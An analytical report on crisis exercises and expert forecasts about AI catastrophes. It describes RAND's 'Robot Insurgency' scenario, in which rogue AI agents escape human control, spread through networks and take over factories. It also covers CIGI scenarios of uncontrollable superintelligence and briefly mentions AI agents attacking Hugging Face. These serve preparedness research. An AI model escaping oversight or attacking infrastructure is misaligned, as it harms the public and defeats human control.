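In a crisis exercise, participants respond to an event as if it had happened, whereas a forecast estimates how likely the event is. Girven, whose team at RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios by October 2025, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". According to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), AI companies are rehearsing for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI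 said it does not treat its exercise scenarios as inevitable. In the same article, many industry insiders said they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The rehearsals could be useful even if that forecast is wrong.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and is designed for 10 to 16 people. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

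In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must recommend a response and decide how to prevent further attacks.

The second turn begins a week later in the game. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The death toll in the first turn is far from civilisation-scale, but agents this widespread could disable the basic functions of many countries.

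In every run, the players discussed who had most likely carried out the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

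The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. It could more easily combine the responses to terrorists and to AI agents, since both involved working with China. Investigators therefore most urgently needed to find out whether China was responsible.

### The cost of blaming the wrong attacker

The table gives invented costs for each response. A cost of zero means that the response suits the real attacker.

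| Response | If China attacked | If terrorists attacked | If AI agents attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 0 | 60: confronts a potential partner | 100: risks war while the agents spread |
| Form a coalition with China against terrorists | 40: gives China time to act | 0 | 20: looks for the wrong culprits |
| Lock down networks with China's help | 50: also shows the attacker how the US defends itself | 20: disrupts the economy more than necessary | 0 |
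| Protect key systems and keep investigating | 20: delays the military response | 10: delays the search | 30: lets the agents spread further |

Suppose officials put the probability that China attacked at 50%, AI agents at 30% and terrorists at 20%. Mobilising then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 42, the highest of the four options, even though China is the most likely attacker. Protecting key systems while investigating has the lowest expected loss, 21. If the officials split the remaining probability equally between terrorists and AI agents, mobilising becomes the best choice only when they are more than 75% sure that China did it.

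The last row covers what the players called "no-regret" options, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, so "no-regret" is too generous a name. The players themselves asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures.

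A government that investigates also loses more if the attacks continue. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. If the losses in the last row doubled, investigating would never be the best choice under the same equal split, and mobilising would become the best choice at about 64%. Fear of another attack can therefore lead a government to act on weaker evidence.

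In practice the three possible attackers overlap. AI agents might have escaped from a Chinese company by accident, or the Chinese government might have released them deliberately. The players wanted ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack. The facilitator told them definitively who was responsible after one week, about a quarter of the time France needed for the refrigerator attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games on a Chinese influence campaign that escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players in those games also struggled to establish who was responsible and choose a response in time.

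### How the four runs differed

The groups had very different levels of government experience.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 50 participants, 17 had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. A difference between two groups could therefore come from the players, the changes or chance.

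All four groups wanted to be able to shut down particular machines and doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a way to attack the AI agents, backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and cooperation with China. Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and players in both disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others replied that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

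Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications. It is worrying that the other three did not raise this, because it would make any of the other measures hard to coordinate. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing an important problem, there is a 32% chance that four groups will all miss it, and about a 6% chance that ten will.

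### An AGI race and five futures

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about the race for AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to develop AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

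Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

The disagreement in "Robot Insurgency" was about something that had already happened, so better evidence could in principle settle it. In "Two Moonshots", the players disagreed about the future and even about what counts as AGI. An independent test of the company's model could show what it can do, but not whether its advantage would last. That is the most important question, and a government might have to consider a preventive attack without ever answering it.

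The workshop that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office looked further ahead. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might look like by 2030. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible scenarios. They chose five:

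- AI progress stalls.
- Advanced AI remains mostly under its users' control but makes society vulnerable.
- Two or more rivals control *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- A single actor controls superintelligence.
- Nobody can control superintelligence.

CIGI favoured extreme scenarios because they are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. In two of the scenarios, superintelligence can be controlled. CIGI considers this highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon, but included them because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control.

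CIGI argues that governments should prepare even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years is only 5%. That justifies some planning, but a government with a limited budget also needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on this danger and how much on others. The workshop was better suited to finding long-term policies than to showing how officials act under pressure. Its suggestions include limits on AI in military decisions and agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation, which would take years to negotiate.

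### Exercises in 2026 and a drill for the grid

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. The government can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this does not let it control copies of the new model.

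The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer for information about the model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The earlier RAND exercises gave players an obvious emergency, whereas this exercise shows that a government might lose time before it recognises one.

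CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise with an opponent who could adapt to the players' decisions, which "Robot Insurgency" and the European exercises lacked. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than the other to win a target.

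The AI agent first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. It then attacked logistics software and IT services that the American team had left exposed, and finally the data that planners use to route cargo. CSIS concludes that China could gain time at a critical moment without doing permanent damage.

The rules explain part of this result. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets, an attacker who knows this needs only six tokens to win a target and can win five at once. The defender would need 28 tokens on each target, or 280 in total, to make all ten safe, so an adaptive attacker will find a weak point in almost any defence. Planners can learn more from the AI agent's choice of targets, provided that it imitates Beijing well, which nobody can check before a real crisis. Like the language models in the crisis simulations, the AI agent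 may also be more aggressive than the people it represents.

Electricity companies practise on a much larger scale. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, holds the GridEx exercise every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. They spent two days working through their own emergency plans at the same time, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third.

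ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that NERC learned from the exercise that coordinating bodies need to communicate better, and that it wants military bases and power companies to develop a shared understanding of how much electricity the bases need. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* lists a sporting event, drones and military threats in the scenario, but no AI. Much of what the companies practised would still help after an AI-assisted attack, because crews restart power stations the same way whoever shut them down. A future exercise could add attackers who break in again after every repair.

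### What an exercise can establish

A missing plan is a weakness even if the scenario that revealed it is very unlikely. Officials who don't know how to shut down a fleet of hacked vehicles have the same problem whether the hacker is a government, a criminal or an AI agent. However, the players may not know about every plan that exists. A junior analyst playing a cabinet secretary might say that the government has no plan when the real secretary's staff have written one. Exercises are therefore most useful if someone checks any apparent gaps with the responsible agencies afterwards.

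The choice of scenario strongly influences what players ask for. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. The players' top priority was better surveillance for disease outbreaks. In "Robot Insurgency", one priority was the ability to analyse AI models quickly. Neither result shows which of the two a government should fund first.

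A request is more convincing when it comes up in several different scenarios. Players in "Robot Insurgency", "Two Moonshots" and the European exercises all wanted the government to be able to assess AI models itself. RAND helped design all three, so the agreement is not fully independent, but the players came from several countries and faced different crises.

The "Robot Insurgency" exercise also cannot show whether a response would work, because the agents take over factories in the second turn regardless of what the players recommend in the first. Players also know that nobody will die and that they won't lose their jobs, which may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis, or more willing to cooperate with a rival. Most know that the exercise is about AGI, which gives them a hint about the culprit that a real committee would lack.

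Four runs are too few to show how often officials would choose a particular response. Even if only half of all similar groups would favour it, four groups in a row would do so one time in 16. More runs of "Robot Insurgency" would make the estimate more precise, but they would measure only how people respond once the crisis has begun, not how likely such an attack is.

Better measurements would also make these exercises more useful. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Brian Donohue of the security company Daylight Security says that exercises without a clear purpose become "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable outcome. RAND's notetakers recorded what players discussed, but Smith and colleagues do not report how long each group took to decide or how many players supported each option. They suggest letting future groups identify the attacker quickly, to see whether it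 helps. If RAND gave this ability to some groups at random and recorded the groups' decisions, it could measure how often faster attribution prevents a mistaken mobilisation against China.

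## Expert surveys and forecasting questions

Crisis exercises don't show how likely an attack is, so researchers also ask people to estimate its probability. The estimates depend heavily on who gives them, what counts as a catastrophe, and whether anyone can later check them.

### Three ways of asking

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons given for them, and the experts can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading others' reasons helps people notice that they have misread a question. But a group can converge on a shared mistake, and Delphi studies usually don't score their members' accuracy.

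In a *forecasting panel*, the same people repeatedly answer questions on many subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the worm survey. The panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer separately every month. Some of their forecasts, such as those for cybercrime losses in 2026, can soon be compared with the outcome.

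On a *prediction platform*, users choose which questions to answer and can change their forecasts at any time. Each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. The platform combines the forecasts into one probability, which may come from a few dozen people who found the question interesting.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of AI risks so far in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three survey rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

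For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the period to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability experts gave to the catastrophic level for three risks.

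| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how far such experts might be from the truth.

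With mitigation, the experts' figure for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, and their figure for weapons and cyberattacks falls by about 43%. Perhaps they thought that governments and companies that take sensible precautions would already be racing less. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

### When does a loss become a catastrophe?

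The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparable in another field, such as the global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so meeting one threshold was enough. On the ladder of harm, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which makes the financial threshold a hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

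*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, Axios' report on the study, opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". But an expert who expected expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody could also have given that figure.

The scale also leaves unclear whether the $100 billion has to come from one event or can build up over five years. If it can build up, $20 billion a year is enough. One expert read it this way and objected that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. By that reasoning, the probability should be close to 100%, because current losses already exceed the threshold.

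The objection is plausible but hard to confirm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would total about $105 billion, but that includes crimes in which nobody used AI. If AI played a part in a quarter of the losses, AI-related losses over five years would be about $26 billion. However, many victims never report their losses, and the FBI's figure leaves out most losses in other countries.

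A crime that involved AI might have happened without it. The panel's experts predicted the losses reported to the FBI under both slow and rapid AI progress, which helps separate losses caused by AI from those that would have occurred anyway.

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

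Linear interpolation for the missing years gives a total for 2026 to 2030 of about $171 billion with slow progress and $242 billion with rapid progress. The difference of about $70 billion is not far below the Delphi study's threshold. Ordinary fraud could therefore come close to counting as a "catastrophe" even while banks, hospitals and power stations kept working.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because the level below catastrophic still ends at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion falls in neither level, and one expert asked which to choose for it.

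The published average could come from experts reading the question differently. In a hypothetical case, if 13 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks added up annual losses and answered 90%, while the other 71 imagined a single disaster and answered 8.5%, the average would be about 21%. The published 21% is therefore poor evidence for a one-in-five chance of civilisation-scale harm.

### What the forecasting panel expects

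Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031.

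Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21%, for weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. These estimates conflict because a harder condition cannot be more likely to be met than an easier one. Much of the conflict would be explained if many Delphi experts added up losses from separate attacks. The Delphi study also counted harms such as the loss of democracy, and the two groups contained different people.

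Fifty deaths is a low threshold because a single train crash could reach it. The panel most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The concern about errors fits recent outages that US officials linked to hurried software updates.

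The panel also considered a far larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That is over 800 million people, well above the minimum for civilisation-scale harm.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The institute describes the risk as five times as high in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. Forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk still agreed that speed matters because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so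 many people.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The Delphi study has no such all-cause baseline. A commenter on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an online summary of the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, AI may have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

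The panel's baseline helps, but people still have to decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some members argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated the older dangers as separate. If a false warning from an AI system started a nuclear war, the first group would count it as an AI catastrophe, but the second might not.

### How leaders rank conflict and cyberattacks

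Rankings of risks are easier to collect than probabilities, but they are also much easier to misread. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation came first, chosen by 18% of respondents, followed by state-based armed conflict with 14%. Cyber insecurity came ninth with 3%.

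The 14% is the share of respondents who chose armed conflict, not a probability of war. If every respondent had put the chance of a trade crisis at 31% and the chance of an armed conflict crisis at 30%, nobody would have chosen armed conflict. Over a two-year period, armed conflict ranked fifth and cyber insecurity sixth. Leaders therefore see the two as similarly serious in the near term, but the survey does not measure how likely they think either is.

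### Two forecasts with known outcomes

Few forecasts about AI-enabled attacks have been tested against events. One exception is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The question opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined probability was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened.

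The rules set a low threshold for disruption, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could qualify. But they also required credible reports that the attackers made substantial use of AI, and a formal assessment linking the attackers to a state. The attack had to take place in one of 19 countries, which did not include Poland or Spain. The January 2026 attempt on Monterrey's water utility involved AI and took place in one of the 19, but it caused no disruption and nobody identified the intruder.

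These conditions can make the probability of "yes" much lower than the probability of an AI-enabled attack. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a state disrupts infrastructure in one of these countries within the period, and a 40% chance that such a disruption uses AI, the chance of an AI-enabled attack is 20%. If investigators document both the use of AI and the link to a state in one in five such attacks, the chance of "yes" is 4%.

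The outcome is also weak evidence about whether 4% was the right forecast. The probability of a "no" was 0.96 if the true chance of "yes" was 4%, and 0.80 if it was 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%. The ratio would exceed 10 only after 13 independent questions of this kind had all resolved "no". A single "yes" would have been five times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one.

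Scoring doesn't solve this problem when there are only a few questions. If the true chance was 20%, then four times out of five a forecaster who said 4% would get a better score than one who said 20%. The 4% was also the last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. The combined forecast from December would be a fairer test of foresight.

The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a stricter condition, requiring that the disaster be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and it did not happen. That outcome is only 1.04 times as likely if the true chance was 1% as if it was 5%, so it barely favours the lower figure.

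In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage before 2032. This is more than twice the chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied for a much smaller event by about the same date.

Forecasting questions can also miss events that nearly meet their criteria. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

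### Who answers, and what their categories mean

The choice of experts can affect a study's result more than anything they learn during it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. With those estimates, a panel of 18 concerned people and four sceptics would average about 16%, while one of four concerned people and 18 sceptics would average below 4%.

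Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through invitations, colleagues' recommendations and a public self-nomination form. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts are. About 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only nine participants worked for leading AI companies. Experts also rated the severity of risks only in their own fields, which they might take more seriously than outsiders would. However, when all 272 experts could choose up to three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, which is evidence against that explanation for this risk.

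Across the forecasting panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A larger sample would therefore not remove all of the uncertainty.

The Delphi study's categories overlap as well. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The weapons category also combines infrastructure outages, runaway malware and mass-casualty terrorism, so readers cannot tell from its 21% which of these the experts fear most.

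MIT Sloan describes "competitive dynamics" as a condition that can intensify other risks, rather than a single harmful use of AI. The definition the experts read covers companies or states that race ahead and release unsafe systems, but it does not mention war, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of inadvertent escalation or a preventive attack.

The chance of at least one of the three catastrophes in the Delphi table depends on how likely they are to happen together. It would be 59%, the sum of the three probabilities, if no two could happen together, about 48% if they were independent, and no higher than 21.5% if they were different names for the same events. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one from the separate figures.

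### Poor calibration on rare events

Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. This is easy to check for common events and very hard for rare ones. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, about one should happen. But if the true chance of each is 2%, there is still a 40% probability that no more than one will, so 100 events are too few to reliably show the error. No one can assemble even that many independent tests of whether AI causes a civilisation-scale disaster.

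Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But the forecasting panel's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths, so reducing every expert estimate by the same proportion would not correct for the difference. Superforecasters may be more sceptical about human extinction than about ordinary disasters, and a good record on short-term political questions does not prove that they are right about either.

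### Have experts underestimated AI progress?

Experts may also be too slow to recognise what AI can do. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the same experts, the share who thought AI would most likely prove to be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% at first to 53% in the panel's eighth survey.

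AISI also underestimated the two Astra models that solved its hardest network simulation. The Delphi experts gave their final answers in November 2025, before those models existed and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some might give higher figures today.

Forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial, expecting far more novices to succeed than did. They may underestimate what AI can do on a computer and overestimate how quickly people can turn that into physical results, though two or three cases are too few to establish this. The distinction matters for terrorism and for damage to power stations, because the attacker needs more than a capable model.

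The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress can be used to estimate how much an error about speed would matter. In an earlier survey, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the risks in the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2050 is about 2% to 4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% and lowering that of slow progress to 10% increases the overall chance only to about 3% to 5%.

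The weights are open to dispute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), an online critique of that survey, argues that the question's wording and framing matter a great deal if the institute presents the answers as probabilities. But even a large correction to the weights changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, whereas the concerned experts and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160.
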